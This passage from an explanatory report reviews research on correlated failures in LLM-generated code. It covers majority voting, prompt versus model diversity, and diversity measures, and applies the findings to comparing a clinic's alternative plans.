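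Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, compared with 419 for the worst group. One program caused more than half of the individual failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. Voting could not correct the shared mistake when two of the three programs made it.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether different prompts lead to different failures. They had 12 models write programs in five languages for 224 problems, using three kinds of prompt. One asked for a direct solution, one for step-by-step reasoning, and one for an unconventional or creative solution.

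For each pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests and their failures are independent, they will share 6 × 6/30 = 1.2 failures on average. The number shared was significantly larger than expected for 66% of pairs on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

They also calculated how much of the benefit of voting remained, compared with independent failures:

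| Group of programs | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| Different models | 44% | 44% |
| Same kind of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| Different kinds of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Using different models helped much more than using different prompts. The prompt most like the methods for generating varied plans asked for an unconventional solution, and it barely changed which tests the programs failed. The models, which wrote programs for contest problems, were mostly smaller or older, so leading models might respond better to such a request.

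For someone choosing plans, a plain count of shared failures is more useful than a comparison with chance. In the clinic's table, plans A and B each fail against four of the five causes, so they would share 3.2 failures on average by chance. They share three, which makes them look independent, but neither plan would help the manager with those three causes.

Programs that fail different tests can also have the same underlying fault. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, but most made the same mistake of looking at the size of a grid and ignoring how its values were arranged. The clinic's table should therefore record why each plan fails. Missing bookings and wrong dates are separate rows, but plan B fails on both because nobody compares the two systems.

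Measuring how much texts differ in meaning cannot replace this kind of test. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models using their answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten other tests. After adjusting for differences in ability, it found that the distance between the models' embeddings did not predict how often they shared mistakes. A measure based on how well two models' texts compress together did predict this, but only weakly, and nobody has shown that it works for several plans from one model.

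There is little evidence on specific methods for generating varied plans. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested temperature on estimates, and Nogueira and colleagues tested creative prompts on programs. Models that list approaches first have solved programming problems that they usually failed with plain sampling, which suggests that some of the extra approaches fail differently. Cully and colleagues directly tested their stored gaits against damage to the robot, but they did not use a language model.

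Nobody appears to have used an outside list of causes of failure to compare plain samples with an equal number of plans from higher temperatures, diverse beam search, listed approaches or a quality-diversity search with a language model. For the clinic, that comparison would take 50 judgements, because five plans from the chosen method and five plain samples would each be tested against five causes.
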